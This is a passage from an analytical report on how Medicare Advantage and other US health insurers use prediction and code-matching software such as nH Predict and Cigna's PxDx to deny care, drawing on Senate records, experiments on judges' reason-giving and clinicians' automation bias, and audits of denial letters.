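The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence for how managers enforced it is weaker, because it comes from three former coordinators, two of them anonymous. According to one internal presentation, coordinators met the target early in 2023, but this proves little, because stays would match the predictions either if staff forced patients out on time or if the predictions were accurate on average.

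The patients' lawyers want records that could help settle this. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues allege that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from nH Predict's predictions. In January 2026 they were still asking the court to order the release of disciplinary records and documents on the tool's development. UnitedHealth opposed the request, arguing that the material was irrelevant to a contract dispute about whether nH Predict replaced doctors.

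There is also a case for using the software. Nursing homes have a history of keeping patients longer than necessary to collect more money, and many patients prefer to recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. An estimate can help a family arrange home care or install safety equipment in time. Several former naviHealth employees told STAT that the tool was useful and that they objected only to how managers applied it. The company told KFF Health News that its predictions "are estimates only", in a story that Medical Xpress (2023) republished. According to the same story, naviHealth's website promoted the technology to insurers as a way to significantly reduce the cost of unnecessary care.

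### The Senate subcommittee's figures

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) draws on a broader set of internal records. The subcommittee's majority staff, who worked for its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. They also obtained denial rates for nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals for intensive therapy, and long-term hospitals for the critically ill.

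| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospital | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, nursing facility | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, rehabilitation hospital | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
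| Humana, long-term hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, nursing facility | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, rehabilitation hospital | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for the three types of post-acute care combined rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all types of care barely changed. Its annual denials for nursing facilities alone rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000. The Senate subcommittee linked the increase to naviHealth because 2022 was the company's first full year managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare.

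The table gives only limited support for blaming nH Predict. It counts requests for admission, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mostly about when coverage of a stay ends. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where the company says it does not use the tool. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing facilities was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. The dates are also uncertain, because UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began doing some of this work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019.

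One internal UnitedHealthcare presentation, from January 2022, does connect nH Predict to admissions. According to its notes, a naviHealth coordinator runs the software while the patient is in hospital "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they meant nH Predict decided admissions. A recommended placement could still have influenced the staff who handled the request.

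The subcommittee's documents contain more detail about other software. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff should review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, reviews became faster and the denial rate rose because reviewers found evidence against requests that they had originally missed. Clinicians still made the decisions, so this is unusually direct evidence that software can change how often people deny care. The minutes do not show whether the additional denials were correct.

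The same committee considered a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which shows clinicians the parts of a medical record that are likely to matter. It cut six to ten minutes from each review. The committee heard that the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial", and that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. This rule is a sensible safeguard, but it also means that the stated reason for a denial would cite the medical record and not the program that selected passages from it.

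CVS's records show how much money can depend on where an insurer sets the threshold for automatic approval. In 2019 the company tested a model at two settings on the same Medicare Advantage requests. One setting approved more of them, including 2.1% that staff thought CVS should have denied. The stricter setting cut these "mistakes" to 1.5%. CVS calculated that the stricter setting would save about $3.6 million and the other would lose more than $400,000.

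CVS said it did not use this model for admission decisions during the years the subcommittee examined. It also said its automated tools could not issue final denials. Reviewers could see the tools' recommendations, but CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read them or base decisions on them.

The subcommittee found no proof that prediction software caused denials at Humana, but it did find that the company revised its letter templates with appeals in mind. In December 2019, a lead medical director edited the templates for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. The changes made the letters clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately. The director also called them "important for denial purposes" and wrote that the criteria for long-term hospitals were among the main reasons Humana could uphold denials on appeal.

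Two years later, Humana trained more than 100 reviewers on requests for long-term hospital care, with materials that stressed its high cost. Humana's denial rate for these requests was 7% higher in 2022 than in 2019. The subcommittee cites a 54% rise from 2020 to 2022, which overstates the effect because the rate had dropped during the pandemic, when Humana suspended some of its requirements.

### How PxDx works

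PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", handles bills for care that patients have already received. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in March 2023, drawing on Cigna's internal records and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who became a Cigna executive, and his team developed it more than a decade ago. He said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

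When the procedure and diagnosis codes on a bill do not match any pair on Cigna's list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director in a batch. The director signs the whole batch electronically without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. The counts come from an internal spreadsheet Cigna used to track its doctors' output. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. Nobody outside the company can calculate PxDx's denial rate, because the number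 of claims it approved is also unclear.

Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. If so, the mismatch between the codes caused the denial, and a different diagnosis code could have led to payment. Having a different doctor sign off would have made no difference.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give further details. It says the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes. Cigna also says that PxDx is not AI, which is consistent with its use of a fixed list. The company argues that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, though the patient may still have to pay the bill.

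Cigna's internal plans for one nerve test suggest that it added the test to the list to save money through denials. The list could speed up payment for tests that staff used to check by hand, but in 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for this test without review, so adding it could not make approval much faster. Cigna went ahead with the change, which it expected to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

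Former executives said the system made financial sense because an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost about that much, so it had been cheaper to pay for them. Signing denials in batches removed most of that processing cost. Muney argued that this let Cigna refuse unnecessary or even harmful care that it had always had the right to refuse, and that lower costs benefit everyone. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

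### The reasons patients received

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients whose claims went through PxDx. In 2021 his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna sent a letter refusing to pay, in which a medical director called the test not "medically necessary". He could not tell from that phrase that a program had compared two codes. If the letter had given the mismatch between them as the reason, his doctor could have checked whether another diagnosis code was more accurate.

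When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the new ground that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That reason was specific to him and may have been the doctor's real reason for rejecting the appeal, but it could not have been the reason for the original denial if nobody had opened his file. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

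With nH Predict, patients can learn their discharge date long before anyone explains it. Gloria Bent, whose husband needed rehabilitation after brain surgery, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth called her with a discharge date before the nursing facility's staff had evaluated him. The caller did not mention an algorithm or explain how the company had chosen the date. naviHealth said its policy is to run the software only after that evaluation, and that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often finds the report only after filing a legal complaint.

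Dolores Millam's case shows that the official reasons for a denial can omit the prediction. She entered a nursing home in August 2020 with a broken leg, and nH Predict estimated that she would stay 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after those 15 days ended, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. The independent reviewer upheld the denial, finding that she had no medical issues requiring daily skilled nursing. A judge later disagreed and ordered full payment. Both decisions were based on her medical condition, and STAT learned of the 15-day estimate from separate records.

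If UnitedHealth is right that its doctors do not rely on the prediction, a notice that cites only Medicare's criteria gives the full reason for the denial. A patient cannot tell from her own file whether the prediction affected the decision. She can use therapy notes to show that she still needs skilled care, but testing the prediction's influence would require comparing patients in similar condition who received different predictions.

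## Whether having to give reasons changes what reviewers decide

Researchers have tested whether having to give reasons changes decisions, mainly in experiments with judges. Other experiments have measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice from software. The participants were not insurance reviewers, so the results apply to coverage review only by analogy.

### Why reasons might constrain a decision

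The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the decision-maker to treating like cases alike. If an insurer ends the 82-year-old woman's nursing coverage because she can walk fifty feet with a walker, it implies that the same ability counts against covering other patients. If it keeps paying for someone who walks just as far, it has to explain the difference or give up the reason. The woman can also challenge the stated reason by showing that she cannot walk that far, or that Medicare's rules do not make walking the test.

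Both effects depend on who reads the reason. Courts publish many of their opinions, and lawyers compare them. A denial letter goes to one patient and perhaps her doctor, who cannot see how the insurer treated anyone else. A phrase such as "not medically necessary" also commits the insurer to very little. The prospect of a challenge can make reasons worse. China Justice Observer reports that some Chinese judges write as little as possible because mistakes are easier to find in a longer judgment. Insurers have the same incentive to keep letters short and general.

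Writing out the reasons for a decision might also change it before anyone reads them. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), a dissertation on Chinese judges, calls this the "it won't write" phenomenon. A judge has an outcome in mind, tries to write the opinion, finds that the law or the evidence doesn't support it, and changes the outcome. A physician who tries to explain why a patient no longer needs daily therapy might likewise find that the therapy notes don't support that conclusion.

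The opposing argument is that reviewers have usually decided before they write a reason and only look for support. They can often find it, because a long medical record is likely to contain some sign of recovery and a criterion such as "daily skilled care" leaves room for judgment. Writing the reason may also make them more confident in a mistake. The effect of requiring a reason therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer is still undecided when they have to come up with one.

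### Research on accountability

Psychologists have studied more broadly how people make decisions when they expect to have to justify them. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research to identify when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. They found that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

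People who must justify a decision tend to move toward their audience's view if they know what it is. If they learn that they must give reasons only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have done. People who must justify how they weighed the evidence tend to consider it more evenly, while those who answer only for the outcome are more likely to stick to a failing course of action.

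The review covers many kinds of judgments and gives no single figure for the size of the effect. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, drew on the review in a chapter about intelligence analysis. The chapter calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing any new form of it in controlled field trials.

### Experiments with judges

Liu's experiments come closer to coverage review, because the participants were professionals who applied written rules to a file. In one, serving judges decided a damages claim against a poor man who had hit someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. Under the law he owed full compensation, but sympathy for him was a reason to award less. All the judges wrote reasons, but Liu randomly assigned some to do so before deciding and others after.

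Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 (65%) awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 (32%) who decided first. Those who decided first were also more confident in their decisions (69% against 56%). Liu takes this as a sign that they had talked themselves into their first reaction. Both groups had to give reasons, so that requirement alone cannot explain the difference in their decisions.

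In a second experiment, 145 judges considered the case of a woman who had driven after three robbers and killed one of them. Some read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken as an official, which was irrelevant to whether she had acted in self-defense.

| Procedure | Average sentence, no mention of bribe | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
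| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing first seems to have removed most of the bribe's effect on sentencing, but the evidence is only marginally significant because each group was small. A one-minute pause worked about as well, which suggests the benefit comes from taking time to think, not from the writing itself. However, the pause did not narrow the gap in conviction rates.

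Liu also checked whether writing reasons made judges ignore information they should use. In a theft case, judges gave a repeat offender about one year more than a first offender, as the law intended, whether or not they wrote reasons first. So writing reasons seems to have reduced the influence of an improper factor without reducing that of a proper one.

The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), adds an experiment on delegation. Judges often have clerks write their opinions, and Liu found that delegating the reasons reinforced bias. An insurer has a similar arrangement when a physician makes the decision and other staff or a program writes the denial letter.

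Other experiments show that legal reasons can hide an improper influence well. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that judges swayed by irrelevant facts justified the result by interpreting flexible standards to suit it, disputing whether a law applied, or drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. An insurer's reviewer can do the same with a standard like "medically necessary" without stating anything false.

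Chinese courts may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most judges had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), judges spent more time reading precedents than statutes, and the precedents seemed to affect their decisions significantly, but their written reasons rarely mentioned them. Medicare's guidance that insurers may not end coverage on a prediction alone could similarly lead insurers to leave the prediction out of their explanations while it still affects their decisions.

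Even when writing out reasons changes decisions, the change may not favor patients. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) examined cases in which a formal legal rule conflicts with a just result. According to a research summary from Bar-Ilan University, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing followed the formal rule more closely and relied less on fairness. In coverage review, this could protect a patient who meets the criteria from a reviewer who wants to save money. It could also hurt a patient who narrowly misses a criterion but clearly needs the care, since a strict denial is easier to write up than an exception.

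### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

An insurance reviewer may also see a program's suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

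Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases with correct advice, and only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect. Doctors were also scored on the evidence they gave for and against their diagnoses. Having to give this evidence evidently did not fully protect them from flawed advice, although the trial had no comparison group without that task.

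Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists grounds for trusting the rest.

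In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the risk from any one wrong AI estimate was higher.

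A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made the errors larger. In coverage review, a larger error could mean ending a nursing stay ten days too early instead of three. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Explaining AI advice may not help people catch its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did make them more likely to follow correct advice.

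Warnings about the advice look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with LLM recommendations, three of which contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on assessments by three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. An insurer could copy this only if it knew how accurate its own software was, and Mello and colleagues report that many insurers do not document that.

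Clinicians do not always adopt what software gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors with a chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence that doctors in that clinic did not copy the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison did not test what they would do with a wrong recommendation, which is the main worry about denials.

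None of these trials compared clinicians who had to justify a decision with clinicians who did not. The case for making reviewers write reasons rests mostly on the experiments with judges, who had no software advising them.

### The dispute over human review

Mello and colleagues warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop" in a policy brief on their article "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review" (Health Affairs, January 2026). They mean a medical professional who formally reviews each denial but not thoroughly enough to stop wrongful ones. They worry about AI summaries that suggest an answer and about insurers that press reviewers to follow the software.

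Mello and colleagues propose changing what the reviewer sees. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the more complex ones without an AI-curated summary of the file or an AI recommendation to deny. Mello and colleagues accept that this would save less time. They also say there is still little concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance, so their proposal rests partly on reasoning about incentives.

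Insurers reply that clinicians already make these decisions. In a letter to state legislators, AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, stated that medical professionals review every request that a participating plan does not approve for clinical reasons, and called this "a standard already in place". *Inside payers' latest plans to streamline prior authorization*, from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, quotes a similar pledge of review by "a licensed and qualified clinician".

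Brian Covino, the chief medical officer of the software vendor Cohere Health, says in Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026) that Cohere's software has lowered denial rates by telling doctors' offices at once when a document is missing. He says this cut missing-information problems by 30% to 40%. These are the vendor's own figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and Mello and colleagues also see value in automating clear approvals.

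The insurers' reply that a clinician makes the final decision may be true without answering the criticism. Mello and colleagues ask what the clinician has seen beforehand and how freely the clinician can disagree. The mammogram results suggest that even a qualified person can follow bad advice. The AMA wants reviewers to have the right specialty and no incentive to deny care, but the insurers mention neither in their pledge.

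Removing AI summaries would also have drawbacks. A reviewer with little time to read a 300-page record might miss a fact that supports the patient's case and that a good summary could include. The experiments on wrong advice do not show whether a neutral summary without a recommendation does more good than harm.

### How coverage review compares

The experiments suggest that reviewers should write the reasons themselves, before deciding. Federal rules do not require either. An employer plan can wait until the patient asks before giving its clinical explanation, and Medicare's detailed explanation comes only after an appeal. The physician who signs a denial does not have to write the letter, so insurers can delegate writing the reasons. In Liu's experiment, delegating the reasons reinforced bias.

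Medicare's 2025 rule on repeated terminations comes closest to getting the timing right, because once a patient has won an appeal, the insurer knows before it ends coverage again that it may have to name a specific change in her condition. The physician can look for that change first and extend the stay if there is none.

Reviewers should also be able to form their own view before seeing the software's output. With nH Predict, a coordinator may have told the family a target date before the physician sees the case. Cohere's reviewers work from items the software has extracted. These arrangements make it hard to know what the clinician would have decided without the software, though they don't make a denial wrong.

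Time is the easiest condition to check. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial, which is too short to consider a case or write a reason. In the bribe experiment, judges who wrote their reasons before deciding took 322 seconds on average, about two minutes longer than those who decided directly. Adding two minutes to each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials of 2024 would take about 137,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 70 people. The actual total would be higher, because medical records are longer than the experimental cases and reviewers would also have to write about requests they end up approving.

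Lerner and Tetlock's findings also suggest that it matters who hears the reasons. An independent reviewer who hears a Medicare appeal is close to the ideal audience, because they are well informed and want to know whether the denial was right. But that reviewer sees a case only if the patient appeals, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Supervisors see the work all the time, and their wishes are easier to guess. naviHealth's coordinators knew that the company compared their patients' total days with the predictions. Being held accountable for that outcome probably affects daily decisions more than having to write a letter that few patients will challenge.

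## What denial letters and reported reasons contain

Insurers typically assemble denial letters from standard parts, and many letters contain few facts about the patient. Auditors, researchers and Medicaid's advisers have found letters in which the reason for the denial was unclear. Some insurers must also report their reasons to regulators in bulk, but the categories are so broad that they reveal little about how the insurer decided.

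### How insurers put a letter together

A reviewer or a program usually starts a denial letter by picking a reason code from a list, which might include "diagnosis inconsistent with procedure" and "not medically necessary". Each code has a template paragraph that explains it. The insurer's software adds the patient's name, the service, the plan provision or coverage criterion, and fixed text on how to appeal. Sometimes a clinician also writes a few sentences about the case in a free-text field, like the one in the Medicare Advantage notice.

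ClaimLetters' *Medical Necessity Denial*, a template from an anonymous website, illustrates the method, although it is not a known insurer's letter. It has blanks for the procedure code, diagnosis code, plan section and clinical policy number. The rest of the passage is fixed. It states that the documentation does not show that the patient met the criteria, and it requires the patient to have first tried conservative therapy, such as physiotherapy before surgery, for six months without success.

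A computer could fill in all those blanks from the claim and a list of policies. The letter would name the patient's diagnosis and a precise rule, so it would look as if someone had reviewed the case carefully even if nobody had opened the medical record. The template also has a section for the rationale, where a reviewer could add facts from the record.

### Drafts by language models

Mello and colleagues report that insurers can already buy AI tools that generate correspondence, but it is unclear how often insurers use them for denial letters. Two studies of doctors' letters requesting approval give some idea of what language models can do with a patient's history.

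*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested three mid-priced models by having them write requests for 45 fictional patients in five specialties. The models received each patient's diagnosis, treatment history and requested treatment, but not the insurer's criteria. Each model averaged between 11.7 and 12.0 on a 12-point scale covering accuracy and the argument for medical necessity. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters, though many lacked billing codes or did not state how long the approval should last.

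*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* covers 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for kidney patients. The clinical reasoning was strong in 26 letters, and the diagnosis codes were correct in 23. Only one letter contained a false statement, which cited a trial of an anemia drug to support a different kind of medicine.

In both studies, the researchers chose the conclusion in advance, and the model wrote an argument for it from the patient's history. A model that drafts a denial letter after the insurer has decided would have the same kind of task, although these studies tested only arguments for approval.

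### What patients and doctors receive

Ershadi, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Authorization Denials Lack Transparency and Accountability*, analyzed 100 consecutive letters denying dermatology treatments at their health system. According to Dermatology Times' *Transparency Gaps in Prior Authorization Denials and Their Impact on Dermatologic Care* (2025), 75% of the letters did not identify who made the decision, and only 7% gave the reviewer's full name. Some gave only initials or an identification number. Without a name, the doctor cannot easily check whether the reviewer knew about skin disease.

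In 41% of the letters, the insurer gave no information about covered alternatives or about step therapy, which requires patients to try certain drugs before the insurer will pay for another. John Barbieri, one of the researchers, said this leaves doctors guessing and delays treatment. A doctor who doesn't know which drug the insurer wants the patient to try first may request a second drug that the insurer also rejects.

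The researchers also checked whether insurers responded to the doctor's arguments when they rejected an appeal. Dermatology Times reports both that only 31% of these rejection letters engaged with the arguments and that about 31% did not. The two figures contradict each other, but under either one, at least three in ten letters did not engage with the arguments. The letters were consecutive, so the researchers could not have picked out the worst ones. However, the study covers one specialty at one health system, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

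For *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), MACPAC interviewed state officials, insurers, providers and patient advocates, and hired the research firm Mathematica to run focus groups with patients and caregivers from eight states. Most focus group participants did not understand why the insurer had denied the service or upheld the denial on appeal. Some denial letters arrived too late to leave enough time to appeal, and some never arrived.

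MACPAC's *Improving the Managed Care Appeals Process* (2023) describes only four groups of four to six people, all of whom had appealed or helped someone appeal. The groups therefore left out people who understood a denial and accepted it, as well as people who were too confused to appeal.

Advocates and providers told MACPAC that many patients receive only generic reasons for denials. One advocate's client got a letter saying that a service was not medically necessary, and later learned that the real problem was a document missing from the provider's file. The reason in the letter suggested that the client had to prove a medical need. If the letter had mentioned the missing document, the provider could have sent it right away.

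Insurers told MACPAC that it is hard to explain a clinical reason at a sixth-grade reading level. Some states also require citations to regulations throughout the letter. These requirements can conflict. For example, "you need care from a nurse every day" is easy to read but leaves out much of what a clinician would need to dispute the denial. MACPAC recommended that CMS issue guidance on making letters clearer. One solution would be to give a short plain-language reason for the patient, followed by clinical details for the doctor.

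Some state regulators offer patients a sample letter for requesting a fuller explanation of a denial. The North Carolina Department of Insurance suggests asking the insurer for the clinical rationale, the review criteria, all notes in the patient's file and a description of what would overturn the denial. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Letter template to request documents used by your health plan* is almost the same. Both first request a detailed description of why the insurer denied the claim, which suggests that the regulators do not expect the denial letter to contain one.

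### What Medicare's auditors found

The most widely cited figure on defective letters comes from *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS). It analyzes CMS's 2015 audits of 19 insurers, which held 140 Medicare Advantage contracts. CMS cited 63 of those contracts (45%) for incomplete or incorrect denial letters. Some letters did not clearly explain the reason for the denial, while others contained wrong information, departed from the approved language or were too hard for patients to understand. The inspector general thought poor letters might be one reason so few people appealed.

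The 45% is a share of contracts, not letters. If an insurer used the same template for ten contracts, one mistake in it could lead to ten citations. CMS also chose insurers to audit partly by risk, so the audited contracts may have been worse than average. The inspector general did not break the figure down by type of defect, so it is unclear how many of the 63 contracts had unclear reasons and how many had only the wrong standard wording.

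CMS's recent audit reports list common problems but don't give a comparable percentage. The *2023 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* (2024), which covers 25 mostly small and medium-sized companies, includes among these problems denial reasons that "were not specific to requested services". CMS advised insurers to check that their notices include the specific criteria behind a medical necessity decision.

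The next year's audits covered insurers with almost 88% of Medicare Advantage members. According to CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, some letters about partial denials did not make clear what the insurer had approved and what it had denied. A logic error in a computer system had also caused mistaken denials. CMS did not report what reasons those patients received, but a letter built from reason codes would presumably have given one of the usual reasons.

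CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes mistakes in notices at insurers that had delegated work to other companies. Some of these companies' systems did not have the new 65-day deadline for appeals, and some letters gave notice of a delay in the decision without the reason for it. CMS also told insurers to give reviewers complete records, so that reviewers do not deny necessary care after reading only a summary. CMS conducted fewer audits in 2025 because of a contracting dispute.

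In all three reports, some notices dismissing a request without deciding it did not mention the patient's right to ask the insurer to cancel the dismissal. Auditors can easily find such an omission by comparing the notice with a list of required contents. To find out whether a stated reason was the real one, they would also need to know how the insurer reached the decision.

CMS warns against using the 2023 and 2024 reports to judge how common these problems are. It also publishes the violations behind its fines, which suggest that insurers face little risk of a penalty for giving a vague reason. The 15 fines from 2023 referrals totaled $448,050 and covered 19 violations. Two of the violations involved notices that left out the appeal rights of providers outside the insurer's network, and none involved an unclear reason for a denial. The 14 fines for 2025 covered 18 violations, none of them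 about denial notices.

In 2025, CMS also tried a faster way of confirming that insurers had fixed problems. For changes to notice templates, it looked at the new documents or held a webinar instead of requiring a full audit with new sample cases. This is a sensible way to check that a missing sentence has been added, but it would not show whether reviewers had started to write better reasons in the free-text field.

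### Reasons reported to regulators

Insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal Marketplace, must report how often they deny claims and why. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) analyzes about 79 million reasons that insurers gave for denying in-network claims.

| Reported reason | Share of reasons, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Other | 36% |
| Administrative | 25% |
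| Service excluded from the plan | 13% |
| No prior authorization or referral | 9% |
| Medical necessity | 5% |

The remaining reasons include lapsed coverage, benefit limits and experimental treatment. More than a third of the total, about 28 million, are in a catch-all category for reasons that fit none of the others. "Administrative" covers duplicate bills, late claims, missing information and unapproved providers. A duplicate bill may not affect the patient, but missing information could mean that the insurer lost a document and left the patient with a large bill.

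The percentages also do not show what share of denied claims had each problem. One claim can add two reasons to the total if an insurer first rejects it for a misspelled name and then rejects the corrected version because the plan excludes the service. Another insurer may stop at the first problem and never check medical necessity, so the 5% could understate how many denied claims would have failed on medical grounds. The data cover only bills for care patients have already received, so they leave out disputes over medical necessity during prior authorization.

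Insurers' figures vary so much that they are hard to compare. A missing prior authorization or referral made up 97% of the denial reasons reported by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, while medical necessity made up 38% of those reported by Molina Healthcare of Mississippi. The data do not link reasons to services, so a regulator cannot tell whether these insurers treat similar claims differently or just classify them differently.

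The classification of denials can shift after a change in coverage rules. *Claim Denials for Cancer-Related Next-Generation Sequencing in Medicare* examines claims for tests that read many genes in a tumor at once. Before Medicare adopted a national coverage policy for these tests, 66% of hospital denials gave lack of medical necessity as the reason. Afterwards, 77% gave the diagnosis as the reason. The researchers could not tell whether both labels reflected a judgment about medical necessity. Among claims that did not come from hospitals or other institutions, 43% of denials had the code "other".

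None of the Marketplace categories shows what part software played in a denial. When PxDx found that two codes on Nick van Terheyden's claim did not match, Cigna told him that the test was not medically necessary. Another insurer could report the same mismatch as administrative or as "other". A regulator therefore could not use these data to count denials from code matching or to find denials influenced by a prediction model.

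For the 2027 plan year, HealthCare.gov insurers will also have to report on requests made before treatment. KFF suggests collecting more specific reasons, such as coding errors and requests for information that the insurer already had. These would help regulators find administrative failures. MACPAC found that only 11 states required Medicaid insurers to report their reasons for denials. To study automated denials, regulators would also need to know whether a fixed rule, a model or a person first proposed each denial.

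### The case for templates

Templates have advantages. An insurer can have lawyers, translators and plain-language editors check a paragraph once and use it thousands of times. Patients with the same problem get the same explanation, and every letter includes the instructions for an appeal. Clinicians who wrote each letter from scratch would probably use more jargon and sometimes forget a required item. When a rule changes, the insurer can update all future letters by editing one document, although a mistake in the template also appears in every letter.

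Standard wording is legally safer for the insurer, too, because it is less likely to include a false statement about the patient or a remark that a lawyer could use in court. An insurer may also prefer a letter with few facts because it gives the patient little to dispute. Humana's revised templates were clearer for patients and were also meant to help the company defend its denials.

An insurer can use a template and still give a specific reason. The template can have fixed text for the rule and the appeal instructions, and a space that a reviewer must fill with facts about the patient.

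### One denial in three versions

In the hypothetical case of the 82-year-old woman with a broken hip, a model predicted that she would need 17 days of nursing care, a case manager proposed ending coverage on day 16, and a physician approved. She could receive any of three explanations for this decision.

| Version | Text of the reason | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "Your stay is no longer medically necessary under Medicare's rules." | The conclusion, without knowing which facts the insurer relied on |
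| Patient-specific | "Medicare covers your stay only while you need skilled care every day. You can now walk fifty feet with a walker, so you no longer need it." | Whether she can walk that far, and whether this means that she no longer needs daily care |
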